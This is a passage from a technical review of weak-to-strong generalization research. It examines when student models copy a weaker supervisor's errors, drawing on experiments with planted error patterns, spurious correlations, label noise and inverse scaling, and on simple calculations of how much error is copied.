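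Networks do not perform this calculation, but it suggests that a prior protects better against rare errors than against frequent ones. A dataset could easily contain more than seven wrong labels of the same kind. To keep the student from copying the error, the prior would have to be very strong, or training would have to stop before the student had used all the evidence.

EleutherAI found that an 8-billion-parameter student outperformed a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room to improve. It then tried to make the student rely more on its prior. In one method, it relabeled the data with the student's own predictions and trained a fresh copy on them. In another, it removed the weak labels that conflicted most with simple classifiers trained on the student's internal activations. Neither gave consistent gains. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training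 may already draw out nearly all of the student's knowledge. However, the AI agents in Wen and colleagues' experiments found ways to use the student's prior knowledge that helped on the chat task.

A student's prior can favour an error over the truth. EleutherAI expects that a student relabelled many times would drift towards whatever rule is most salient to it, whether or not that rule relates to the task. If length is more salient than correctness, the prior makes the length bias easier to copy.

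Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the role of pretraining more directly. They took snapshots from successive stages of pretraining, 154 of one language model and 317 of another, and trained each on weak labels for judging chatbot replies. Students from the earliest snapshots did not beat their supervisors, but later ones did, and the improvement then levelled off.

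These experiments are strong evidence that pretraining matters, but they do not isolate the effect of the prior. Yao and colleagues kept each snapshot's features fixed and trained only a final linear layer. More pretraining could have made the truth easier to find, or added features the student needed to represent the truth at all.

Theorists have shown in simplified models how a prior can make up for gaps in supervision. Moniri and Hassani analyse a single training step on a task with an easy part and a hard part. Their student learns the easy part from the supervisor and keeps the hard part from pretraining, even though the supervisor cannot learn it. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse many steps for a student that knows roughly where to look for the relevant feature but not the feature itself. They prove that it finds the feature quickly,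 in a number of steps that depends on the size of the region it searches and not on the full size of the input. However, their guarantee requires a supervisor that is already nearly right and does not promise a more accurate feature than the supervisor's, so it explains fast learning better than the rejection of large errors.

### Correctly labelled neighbours

Copying a mistake can also make a student fit the supervisor's other labels worse. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, illustrate this with a supervisor that labels reviews positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". It would wrongly label "I was having a horrible day until I saw this wonderful film" as negative.

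A student that sees only which words occur in a review can reproduce every label, including the wrong ones, by putting all its weight on those two words. Lang and colleagues report that a linear classifier built on SentenceBERT, a network that places texts with similar meanings close together, improves on the same labels. In SentenceBERT's representation, the review about the wonderful film is close to many other positive reviews, most of which are labeled correctly.

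The formal argument rests on two properties:

- **Robustness:** the student gives most inputs the same answer as most of their neighbours, such as paraphrases.
- **Expansion:** wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. For any large enough set of wrongly labelled inputs, making up a share p of all the wrongly labelled ones, the neighbours make up more than c × p of the correctly labelled ones.

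Suppose a class contains 1,000 inputs, 200 of them wrongly labelled, and c is 0.5. If a perfectly robust student copies half of the wrong labels, it matches 100 more training labels. But the neighbours of those 100 inputs include more than 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the 800 correctly labelled inputs, or more than 200, and the student must get these wrong too. It loses more matches than it gains, so training pushes it away from the mistakes.

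More generally, if the supervisor's error rate in the class is α, the student cannot benefit from copying its errors when c is at least α / (1 − α). This threshold is 0.25 for an error rate of 20% and 0.67 for 40%, so a less accurate supervisor's errors must be better surrounded by correct labels for the condition to hold. Lang and colleagues assume that α is below one half in every class. Their results are more general than this calculation because they require students to be robust only on average.

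The protection is weakest for errors that cluster together. If a supervisor approves almost every long wrong answer, the nearest neighbours of a long wrong answer will mostly be other long wrong answers with the same mistaken label, leaving few correct labels nearby to prevent copying. The definition of expansion also exempts small sets of errors, so a student could copy a small, isolated group of mistakes with little penalty.

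Xue and colleagues object that this account explains correction only by the student's failure to fit the wrong labels (underfitting). In their example, the student fits the wrong labels and still does better on new inputs. Correctly labelled neighbours are therefore one obstacle to copying, but students can avoid errors without them.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on the neighbourhood account by proposing that overlap points, inputs that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one, make correction possible. A supervisor that has learned only the easy pattern can still label these inputs correctly. The student can then learn the hard pattern from those labels and use it on inputs without the easy pattern, where the supervisor has no basis for a label.

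### Early correction and later decline

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, worked out this process for a specific pair of networks. Each input resembles a simple image with three patches. Two patches carry signals about the correct class, and the third contains noise. An input's signals can be all easy, all hard or a mix of both. The supervisor is a linear network that learns the easy signals, but no linear network of this kind can do better than chance on inputs with only hard signals.

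The student is a two-layer network whose units output the larger of zero and their input. It could imitate the supervisor perfectly, including its errors, because a pair of such units can reproduce any linear function, since max(0, a) − max(0, −a) = a. Yet Oh and colleagues prove that, with enough weakly labelled data, at some early point in training the student gives the true answer on every training input, including those with wrong labels, and makes almost no mistakes on new inputs.

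In simulations with a supervisor that was 85% accurate, the outcome depended on the number of weak labels:

- With 75 labels, the student fitted all of them and ended close to the supervisor's accuracy.
- With 2,000 labels, it again fitted them all but outperformed the supervisor.
- With 20,000 labels, it reached near-perfect accuracy early on, then got worse as training continued.

Oh and colleagues prove the early correction but not the later decline. In their experiments, accuracy often later fell to the supervisor's level or below. They suggest that the student quickly fits the correct labels, which then have little influence on training, while the wrong labels still produce large losses and so increasingly determine what the student learns. Yao and colleagues saw a similar slow return towards the supervisor's error in simulations with 2,000 training steps.

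A test on altered images of handwritten digits gave a less clear result. Students were 1.4 percentage points less accurate than their supervisors with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. Training always ran for 300 passes through the data. The rise and fall matches the theory, but accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the evidence is only suggestive.

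The amount of copying therefore depends on when training stops. A test of the mid-strength hypothesis that compares supervisors could show little copying if training stops early and a great deal if it stops later, even with the same models and labels.

### Which errors are easiest to copy

A student is most likely to copy errors that it can represent and that lie in a dominant direction of its representation. The errors must also be frequent enough for the wrong labels to outweigh the student's prior and affect the training loss.

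Copying also depends on how consistently the supervisor errs, because a student tends to give similar inputs the same answer. If the student treats all long wrong answers alike and the supervisor approves 90% of them, the student fits the labels best by approving them all, so it also gets wrong the 10% that the supervisor correctly rejected. If the supervisor approves only 40%, the student does best by rejecting them all and copies none of the errors. A modest change in the supervisor's consistency can therefore greatly change how many errors the student copies.

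A more accurate supervisor makes fewer errors, which by itself makes students less likely to copy them. The errors that remain could still be more consistent, and so easier to learn.

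## Equal error rates with different error patterns

In theory, equally accurate supervisors can affect a student very differently. To test this, researchers hold the error rate fixed, change which labels are wrong, and see what the student learns. In most of these experiments, they plant the errors themselves, so they know the pattern in advance.

### Predictable errors and random flips

Burns and colleagues began with a case in which the student could reproduce every supervisor exactly. They ran science questions from the SciQ dataset through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and recorded the features the model used to represent each question. Each supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k features. The student was a linear classifier that used all of them, so it could imitate any supervisor by giving zero weight to the features the supervisor lacked. The supervisors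 trained on 10,000 examples with true answers, then relabelled another 13,000 for the student.

The students barely improved on their supervisors. On test questions, they agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so students and supervisors shared many errors. Agreement was still below 100%, which Burns and colleagues attribute to limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

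They then randomly flipped some of the true answers to match the accuracy of each earlier supervisor. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels.

Random flips do so little damage because they shrink the average label without changing its sign, provided fewer than half the labels are flipped. If the two answers are +1 and −1 and each label is flipped with probability η, the average label is (1 − 2η) times the true answer. A student with enough data can therefore recover the true answer, and the number of labels it needs grows roughly as 1 / (1 − 2η)². At an error rate of 30%, it takes about six noisy labels to match one clean label, and at 45% it takes about 100.

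Burns and colleagues also combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping varying shares of the 300-feature supervisor's labels. The student's accuracy was close to the supervisor's before the flips, so the student had removed the added noise but gained little beyond that.

Performance gap recovered (PGR) can be high even when the student copies all of the supervisor's original errors. Suppose the original supervisor is 90% accurate and the ceiling model 95%. Flipping a fifth of the supervisor's labels lowers their accuracy to 74%. A student that filters out the flips but copies the original errors scores 90%, so its PGR relative to the noisy labels is (90 − 74) / (95 − 74) = 0.76.

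Adding noise to a supervisor's labels should therefore not remove a student's patterned errors. When Burns and colleagues added noise to ordinary weak labels, the students reproduced the labels less well, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

These experiments give no reason to expect error imitation to peak at middling supervisor strength. A classifier with very few features is a poor supervisor, but its errors follow a simple rule that the student can represent as easily as the rules of better supervisors. If students copy nearly all errors at every supervisor strength, the number they copy falls as supervisors improve. When the errors are random label flips, students copy almost none of them at any strength.

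### Errors planted by rule

The next experiment used the standard setup, with language models as students. For each dataset, Burns and colleagues compared six sets of labels with the same error rate. One set came from an ordinary weak model. For the others, they started from the true answers and flipped just enough of them to match that model's accuracy, choosing:

- items at random
- the longest items, measured in characters
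- the shortest items
- the items on which the ceiling model was least confident
- the items on which the ceiling model was most confident and also right

PGR varied enormously between these sets. Students learned the errors on the longest items much faster than the ordinary weak model's errors. With the weak model's labels, students often generalised well at first and then took on the supervisor's errors, whereas with random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training. Burns and colleagues conclude that students generalise better when the errors are harder to imitate.

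The longest-item errors follow a different rule from the length bias in earlier examples, where the supervisor approves long answers whether or not they are right. Here, a 70% accurate supervisor answers the shortest 70% of items correctly and the rest incorrectly. To copy it, the student has to work out the right answer and then reverse it if the item is long. A weighted sum of correctness and length cannot express this rule, but a network can learn it when all its parameters are free to change. Students still learned it quickly, so knowing the right answer does not stop a student from copying an error, and the student needs that knowledge to copy this kind of error.

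The result supports the hypothesis's claims that students can represent some patterned errors and that training makes students adopt them. It doesn't show which real supervisors make such errors, because Burns and colleagues chose the rules. They note that error patterns that generalise well, such as random noise, are easy to pick but very unlike human errors. The set based on the ceiling model's low confidence is also hard to interpret, because a student might get those items wrong whatever the labels.

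A smaller experiment planted errors in a task with more than two possible answers. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned Laya, a model of about 395 million parameters that chooses between named options, such as the departments that could handle a customer's message. Trained on 2,818 clean examples, it was 86.9% accurate. They then corrupted the training labels in two ways:

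| Change to the training labels | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% replaced by a random wrong option | −0.2 |
| 20% replaced by a random wrong option | −3.4 |
| 40% replaced by a random wrong option | −8.7 |
| 20% replaced by the most easily confused option | −7.4 |

At a 20% error rate, confusable errors did more than twice as much damage as random ones, and almost as much as random errors at a 40% rate. On a question with 12 options, random replacement gives each wrong option less than 2% of the labels for a given right answer, while confusable replacement gives 20% to a single wrong option. The mislabelled examples were chosen at random, so Laya could learn a tendency towards a particular mistake but not which examples would have it.

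Each figure for corrupted labels comes from one training run. Khan and Misri used the test questions to identify the confusable options, which they say may exaggerate the difference. They did not try replacing each answer with one fixed but arbitrary wrong option, so the damage could come from concentrating the errors on one option or from choosing a confusable one.

Someone who picks supervisors by accuracy alone could therefore choose badly. In Li and Cai's simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly over all directions, but only 0.34 when the errors were structured. Li and Cai leave open whether real supervisors behave the same way as the simulated ones.

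### The weak label in the prompt

In their most extreme test, Burns and colleagues stated the weak label in every prompt, for example "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student then only had to repeat the supervisor's opinion to fit the weak labels perfectly.

| Training method | Usual average PGR | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
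| With the confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss is an extra training term that rewards students for confidence in their own predictions. It still helped on several tasks but lost most of its usual benefit.

A PGR near zero does not always mean that the student copied its supervisor, but there is little doubt that it did here. The same kind of models normally recover part of the gap, and the only change was the addition of an easy way to imitate the supervisor. The students imitated it despite what they had learned about the tasks in pretraining.

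The test prompts also contained the supervisor's answer, so these students never had to learn how the supervisor makes mistakes. An ordinary student has to predict what the supervisor would have said without seeing its answer. The experiment shows what happens when imitation takes no effort, but not how close ordinary students come to that condition.

### Knowledge that survives copying

A student that repeats its supervisor's errors may still represent the right answers internally. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 12 datasets to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. As with the longest-item rule, the errors depend on a simple cue. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activations to tell true statements from false ones.

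They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The best probes recovered 89% of the gap in AUC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probes. The models therefore still had the information needed to answer correctly after they had learned to give wrong answers.

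Burns and colleagues found something similar after training on ordinary weak labels. Linear probes trained on true answers averaged 72% accuracy on the activations of the original pretrained model, and 78% after the model had been fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true answers gave 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had made the truth easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers were less accurate than the probe's.

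In the hypothesis, copying refers to a student's answers. These results suggest that someone with enough true labels to train a probe could undo some of this copying, but people may lack those labels on tasks they cannot judge.

### Supervisors that rely on the background

Planted errors follow a rule the experimenter chose, but supervisors can also learn a simple rule from their own training data. In photographs, cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model trained on such photographs may judge the animal partly by its background. It will then tend to misidentify the animals in the less common photographs of cows in deserts and camels in pastures. The link between animal and background is a spurious correlation, because the background accompanies the right answer without determining it.

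In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei analysed this situation for linear regression. Their supervisor and student can both represent the truth. The supervisor errs because it learns from a limited number of noisy labels and because its features entangle the animal with the background. The student's features separate the two better.

The result depends on the minority's share of three sets of data: the supervisor's training data (ℓ), the data it labels for the student (u) and the test data (t). The formulas are simplest when the student has plenty of weak labels and represents backgrounds in a way unrelated to the supervisor's:

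supervisor error = c × (p + S(t − ℓ)²)

student error = c × (1 + S(u − ℓ)²)

Here c depends on the noise and the amount of data in the supervisor's training. The number p is one more than the number of background features the supervisor uses, and S measures how sharply those features separate typical from untypical photographs. The table shows the errors in units of c for p = 2, S = 20 and a balanced test set (t = 50%).

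| Minority share in supervisor's training data | Minority share in weakly labelled data | Supervisor error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 50% | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 40% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 40% | 10% | 2.2 | 2.8 |

The student does best when the weakly labelled data has the same mix as the supervisor's training data, even if that mix is very unbalanced. In the last row, where the mixes differ, the student ends up worse than its supervisor, and more weak labels would not help.

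This happens because this student cannot represent the supervisor's background-dependent errors, so it averages over them. When the student's training data has the same mix of typical and untypical photographs as the supervisor's, the errors on the two kinds offset each other as much as possible. A different mix leaves a larger remainder, which the student learns as if it were information about the animals. If the student's background features resemble the supervisor's, the student can represent more of the errors directly, and it gains less when the mixes match.

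Liu and colleagues tested the theory on four image datasets. In three, the background correlates with the species of bird, the kind of pet or the type of object. In the fourth, a person's age correlates with their gender. The minority of images that break the correlation made up at most 5% of the original training sets. The researchers froze pretrained image models and trained only a final layer.

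When a supervisor had learned from balanced data, students gained more as the weakly labelled data they trained on became more balanced. The opposite happened when the supervisor was biased by training on the original unbalanced data. Students improved on that supervisor in all four datasets when their own data was equally unbalanced, but the gain fell as their data became more balanced, even though balancing is a common remedy for spurious correlations.

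Liu and colleagues then tried to repair the students by training them a second time, only on the examples about which they were most confident. They replaced cross-entropy with a generalised version:

loss = (1 − pᵠ) / q

where p is now the probability the student gives to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula becomes ordinary cross-entropy. Larger values penalise strong disagreement less. For a weak label that the student considers only 1% likely, cross-entropy is 4.6, while the generalised loss with q = 0.7 is 1.4, so a student that is sure a label is wrong comes under less pressure to accept it.

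This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4% to 12% across the datasets. On the bird dataset, accuracy for the worst-served group rose 21% in relative terms.

With biased supervisors and balanced data for the student, most of the benefit came from selecting confident examples. Using all the examples lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by 1 point or less. The selection left out a larger share of the minority images than of the others, which brought the proportions in the student's data closer to those in the supervisor's. The remedy may therefore work partly through this closer match, and not only by helping the student recognise wrong labels.

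These experiments show that the same supervisor can be a good or a bad teacher depending on what it labels. They do not hold the error rate fixed, because a biased supervisor makes more mistakes when more of the images are atypical. A comparison of supervisors of different strengths would need to keep the mix of inputs constant, or it could show a peak caused by the inputs rather than by supervisor strength.

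Salient features can also mislead a model that has seen no wrong labels. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) reports tests of methods that train a model without labels or with labels only for easy examples. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, all but one of the methods produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. If a supervisor's errors also followed political leaning, its labels would reinforce a tendency such a model already has.

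### A real labeller compared with random flips

Planted rules are cleaner than real errors. In *From Theory to Decision Rule*, Xu, James and Ryu (2026) compared random flips with the actual mistakes of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They trained smaller image networks on BiomedCLIP's labels together with 10 to 1,000 expert labels. For comparison, they trained the same networks on true labels flipped at random at BiomedCLIP's error rate. The ranges below cover the different numbers of expert labels.

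| Task | Error rate | Student AUC, BiomedCLIP's errors | Student AUC, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour in lymph-node tissue, yes or no | 27.2% | 0.841–0.854 | 0.938–0.958 |
| Eight kinds of skin lesion | 20.5% | 0.592–0.738 | 0.782–0.813 |
| Fifteen labels for chest X-rays | 28.3% | 0.619–0.627 | 0.575–0.600 |

On the tissue images, BiomedCLIP's AUC was about 0.84, and the students trained on its labels scored roughly the same. The choice of student hardly mattered, as six networks with 8 to 89 million parameters all scored between 0.841 and 0.865. This differs from the language experiments, in which larger students agreed less with their supervisors' errors. A likely reason is that the image students had little relevant knowledge with which to correct the labels, since most had learned only from everyday photographs. They were also smaller than BiomedCLIP, which has about 400 million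 parameters, so this is not weak-to-strong training in the usual sense.

The result for skin lesions is harder to interpret because BiomedCLIP judged only whether each lesion was malignant or benign, so its labels could not distinguish all eight kinds. Some of the students' disadvantage comes from this missing information rather than from copied mistakes.

On the chest X-rays, the random flips were worse. Most of the conditions are rare, so flipping labels at the same rate for every image adds far more false cases than there are true ones. If 20 of 1,000 patients have a condition, a flip rate of 28.3% leaves about 14 of them correctly labelled and adds about 277 false cases. With unlimited data a student could still recover the right ranking, but these students had only 5,000 weak labels. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, but that still gave some information about most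 of the conditions. Whether patterned errors are worse than random ones at the same error rate therefore depends on what information the labels still carry about the truth and how much data the student has.

One of the 15 X-ray labels is "No Finding", meaning that the image shows none of the listed conditions. On this label, a student with 50 expert labels and 50,000 weak ones had an AUC of 0.284, far below chance. This is probably because the researchers applied BiomedCLIP's abnormality score to every label, including "No Finding", which means the opposite. The supervisor was worse than guessing on this label, but its errors followed a simple rule that the student learned.

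A strong labeller's few errors can also follow a pattern. Khan and Misri had a language model from another family label their test questions, and it disagreed with 3.5% of the original labels. Thirty-three of the disagreements were on questions with named options, and in 16 of those the second model chose the option that Laya most easily confused with the original answer. The numbers are small and some of the original labels may be wrong, but about half of these 33 disagreements fit a pattern that a student could learn.

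## How a mid-strength peak could arise

Supervisors of different strengths differ in how many errors they make and how easily a student can learn those errors. Whether students copy the most errors from mid-strength supervisors depends on how both quantities change with supervisor strength.

### The condition for a peak

Let E be the supervisor's error and c the share of it that the student copies. The copied error is then E × c. If the student makes no other mistakes, its gain over the supervisor is E × (1 − c).

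Stronger supervisors have a smaller error E, so the copied error can rise with strength only if c, the fraction of E that the student copies, grows by a larger factor than E shrinks. For example, if E falls from 0.40 to 0.25, it shrinks by a factor of 1.6, so c must grow by a factor of more than 1.6 for the student to copy more error.

The table below applies this condition to three invented supervisors, weak, middling and strong, with errors of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.08.

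| How the share varies | Share copied, c | Copied error, E × c | Gain, E × (1 − c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0.10, 0.60, 0.90 | 0.040, 0.150, 0.072 | 0.360, 0.100, 0.008 |
| Stays constant | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.200, 0.125, 0.040 | 0.200, 0.125, 0.040 |
| Peaks in the middle | 0.10, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.040, 0.175, 0.024 | 0.360, 0.075, 0.056 |

In the first row, the copied error peaks at the middling supervisor even though the share copied, c, keeps rising. From the weak supervisor to the middling one, c grows sixfold. From the middling one to the strong one, c grows only 1.5-fold, while E shrinks by a factor of about 3. The strong supervisor's errors are the easiest to copy, but there are few of them. With a constant share, the copied error falls as supervisors improve.

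Copied error cannot exceed E, so it must eventually fall as supervisors approach perfection. The rise before the peak is harder to justify, as it requires students to copy little from the weakest supervisors. In this example, the middling supervisor can pass on at most 0.25, even if its student copies every error, so a peak there requires the weak supervisor's student to copy less than 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5%, of its supervisor's errors.

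A peak of this kind would have the strange consequence that better labels could produce a worse student. If E is an error rate and students make no other mistakes, then in the first row the student of the 60% accurate supervisor would be 96% accurate, while the student of the 75% accurate supervisor would be only 85% accurate. In practice, mistakes unrelated to copying could hide this effect.

### When performance gap recovered would dip

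If E is a squared error and the truth lies in the student's function class, the earlier formula for transmitted error makes performance gap recovered (PGR) equal to 1 − c. PGR then tracks the share copied, not the amount. The three rows of the table give these PGRs:

| How the share varies | Weak supervisor | Middling supervisor | Strong supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises throughout | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
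| Stays constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Peaks in the middle | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Only the last row has a dip in the middle. In the first row, the strong supervisor seems the worst by PGR, although it passes on less than half as much error as the mid-strength one.

PGR can also dip in the middle without a peak in copied error. If the shares were 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30, PGR would dip, but the copied error would fall from 0.200 to 0.150 to 0.024. A dip in PGR is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a peak in copied error.

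PGR no longer equals 1 − c when the student would make errors even with true labels. Suppose its error rate with true labels is 0.04 and the share of supervisor errors it copies is always 0.50. The PGRs for the weak, mid-strength and strong supervisors are then 0.44, 0.40 and 0. The strong supervisor's student lowers the error rate by 0.04 by filtering out supervisor errors but raises it by 0.04 with its own, so its PGR is 0 even though it copies the same share as the other students.

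### Why middling supervisors might follow simple rules

Some language models get worse at a task as they grow, which may help explain where patterned errors come from. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes the winning entries in a contest to find such tasks. For several entries, it attributes the decline to a distractor task, an easier task that resembles the real one. In one entry, the questions contain a negation, and a model that overlooks it answers the opposite question. Small models can do neither task and answer roughly at random. Larger models can do the distractor task and confidently give its answer, which is wrong. Still larger models may learn to do the real task, in which case performance recovers.

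In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) found such recoveries when they ran Google's PaLM models, with 1 billion to 540 billion parameters, on the contest's 11 prize-winning tasks. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, fell throughout on four and rose throughout on one. They suggest the same three stages as an explanation, which they call speculative and did not test.

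These stages resemble the hypothesis, except that "medium" here refers to a model's size. On a task made up entirely of negated questions, a model that overlooks the negation scores below chance, so it is not a mid-strength supervisor. It can be one only if its simple rule usually gives the right answer. Suppose that 80% of the questions in a yes-or-no test are plain and 20% contain a negation:

| Supervisor | Accuracy on plain questions | Accuracy on negated questions | Overall accuracy | Errors from overlooking negation, per 1,000 questions | Other errors, per 1,000 questions |
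|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, guesses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 500 |
| Medium, overlooks negation | 95% | 5% | 77% | 190 | 40 |
| Large, notices negation | 95% | 95% | 95% | 0 | 50 |

A student that copied every negation error and no others would copy 190 errors per 1,000 questions from the medium supervisor and none from the other two. The medium supervisor's rule explains both its fairly high accuracy and 83% of its mistakes. This is probably the most natural way for the hypothesis to be true.

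Real test sets mix questions of different kinds. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) compared 56 models on six multiple-choice datasets and grouped the questions by difficulty. On the hardest questions, models got worse and then better as training compute increased. On the easiest, they improved, got worse and then improved again. The early trends roughly cancelled out, so overall performance stayed flat until the models passed a threshold.

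This fits the hypothesis less well than it first appears to. The early decline on hard questions occurred in models whose overall accuracy had not yet begun to rise sharply, so by that measure they would be very weak supervisors rather than mid-strength ones. Wu and Lo also measured each question's difficulty by how well those same models did on it. As a model moves from guessing to preferring particular answers, it will do worse than chance on some questions and better on others. Sorting questions by these results tends to label the first group hard and the second easy, so part of the contrast between hard and easy questions may come from the sorting.

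One of their examples shows how weak a distractor's pull can be. A physics question asks which way heat doesn't flow according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, the smaller models gave the correct option a probability of 0.18. They gave 0.29 to the option that would be correct without the negation, but they gave another wrong option the same probability.

The contest tasks are also limited as evidence about supervisors in other ways. The organisers chose 11 winners from more than 80 entries, partly for how strongly performance fell as models grew, so the winners cannot show how common distractors are. The models also answered from prompts, whereas supervisors in the standard setup first train on true answers. Wei and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt stopped the steady decline on all four tasks where it had persisted. Training on thousands of true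 answers could remove many distractor errors.

### Simple rules among very weak supervisors

The hypothesis also requires that students rarely copy the weakest supervisors' errors. But a supervisor no better than chance may still follow a simple rule, such as approving every answer, which a student could learn from very few labels. The student would then copy all of the supervisor's errors. Copied error would be 0.50, higher than is possible with any supervisor that is more accurate than chance. If the weakest supervisors behaved like this, copied error would be highest for them.

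Even errors with no obvious rule may not be random. A trained network normally gives the same output whenever it receives the same input, so its errors depend on the input in some way. They are effectively noise for a student that cannot learn this dependence. For instance, a small model that performs barely above chance might respond to odd features of the wording, which a student might miss in 1,000 examples but learn from a million. Whether a very weak supervisor's errors are effectively random therefore depends partly on the student and its data.

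### Filtering labels by confidence

A preliminary experiment by Burns and colleagues seems to show that the nature of errors changes as supervisors improve. They trained students on only the 5% to 20% of examples in each class that the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when the weak labels were only around 60% accurate, but stopped helping once they were 70% to 80% accurate. They saw the same pattern in the language tasks and in chess.

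The hypothesis could explain a mid-strength peak. A poor supervisor may be less confident in its wrong answers, so filtering by confidence removes many of its errors. A better one may follow a simple rule and be equally confident in its right and wrong answers. If the medium supervisor in the negation example had trained on true answers without learning to account for negation, it would learn to be about 77% confident in every answer. Its confidence would be accurate on average, but filtering by it would not remove the errors.

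However, random errors could produce the same result, because filtering also throws away most of the data. By the earlier rule for random flips, n labels are worth roughly n × (1 − 2η)² clean ones, where η is the error rate. Take 10,000 labels and keep the most confident fifth:

| Accuracy of all labels | Value of all 10,000, in clean labels | Accuracy of the 2,000 kept (assumed) | Value of those kept, in clean labels |
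|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400 | 80% | 720 |
| 75% | 2,500 | 100% | 2,000 |

Filtering is worthwhile when labels are 60% accurate, but at 75% it loses information even if every label it keeps is right. The break-even accuracy is at most about 72% when filtering keeps a fifth of the labels, and about 61% when it keeps a twentieth.

This simple calculation puts the change near where Burns and colleagues observed it, without assuming that better supervisors make more patterned errors. It does not apply directly to chess, where there are many possible moves, and it ignores the loss of variety when a student sees only easy examples. Burns and colleagues also did not report whether filtering changed how many errors students copied. The experiment is therefore compatible with the hypothesis but barely supports it.

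### Three predictions without a peak

Other accounts of copying predict different curves. The next table shows what simple versions of three such accounts predict for the supervisors with errors of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.08.

| Prediction | Share copied | Copied error |
|---|---|---|
| The student copies everything | 1, 1, 1 | 0.400, 0.250, 0.080 |
| Better supervisors are harder to copy (here c = E) | 0.40, 0.25, 0.08 | 0.160, 0.063, 0.006 |
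| The student's error is the same with any supervisor | 0.10, 0.16, 0.50 | 0.040, 0.040, 0.040 |

None of these has a peak in the middle. Copied error falls in the first two cases and stays flat in the third.

### Complete copying with enough data

Burns and colleagues expect that a student trained on unlimited weak labels would imitate its supervisor perfectly. If they are right, this should hold even for a very weak supervisor, provided the student is strong enough to model it accurately.

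Evidence from language models supports this. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports experiments in which students learned from the outputs of smaller teachers, using between 8 billion and 512 billion tokens (pieces of text). Students outperformed their teachers only when this data was limited. With enough data, their loss rose again to match the teacher's. The paper's explanation is that a larger student can represent its teacher's function, and the teacher's outputs on enough inputs eventually determine that function. This explains why students match their teachers when given a great deal of data, but not why they do better with less.

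If training eventually leads students to copy their supervisors completely, any mid-strength peak must be temporary. Suppose mid-strength supervisors follow simple rules that a student can learn from 10,000 labels, while very weak ones behave so erratically that learning to predict them takes 10 million. With 100,000 labels, the student copies the mid-strength supervisors but not the weak ones, so copying peaks at mid-strength. With 100 million, it copies both, and the weakest supervisors pass on the most errors because they make the most. If this explanation is right, the peak should move towards weaker supervisors as the number of labels grows.

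A student that knows every rule its supervisor knows may still be unable to imitate it. If the supervisor wavers between two rules, its labels follow neither, so the student must also be able to represent the mixture. A student may therefore have to be much stronger than its supervisor to copy it completely.

More labels sometimes help the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses students that train to convergence without regularisation. In its linear model, a student outperforms its supervisor only within certain ranges of the number of weak labels. With too few labels it learns too little of the task, and with too many it inherits the supervisor's noise. In a second model, where the student has more features than the supervisor, the scarcer of the student's two resources, labels or features, determines how much of the supervisor's error the student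 filters out. If features are scarcer, extra labels help.

In these models, the best result can occur at an intermediate number of labels. This is different from the worst result occurring with a supervisor of intermediate strength, but an experimenter who gave stronger supervisors more examples to label could easily confuse the two.

### Errors that get harder to copy

Christiano and colleagues' argument about human simulators implies that the share copied falls as supervisors improve. Since E falls too, copied error would fall even faster. But if capable models' errors also become more alike, that could push the share up.

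A similar decline appears in a mathematical model where supervisors vary only in size. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied two-layer networks whose first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. A network's strength is its width, meaning the number of units it has. The supervisor fits the truth as well as its width allows, so its errors come only from that limit. The student is infinitely wide and trains on the supervisor's outputs for a limited time.

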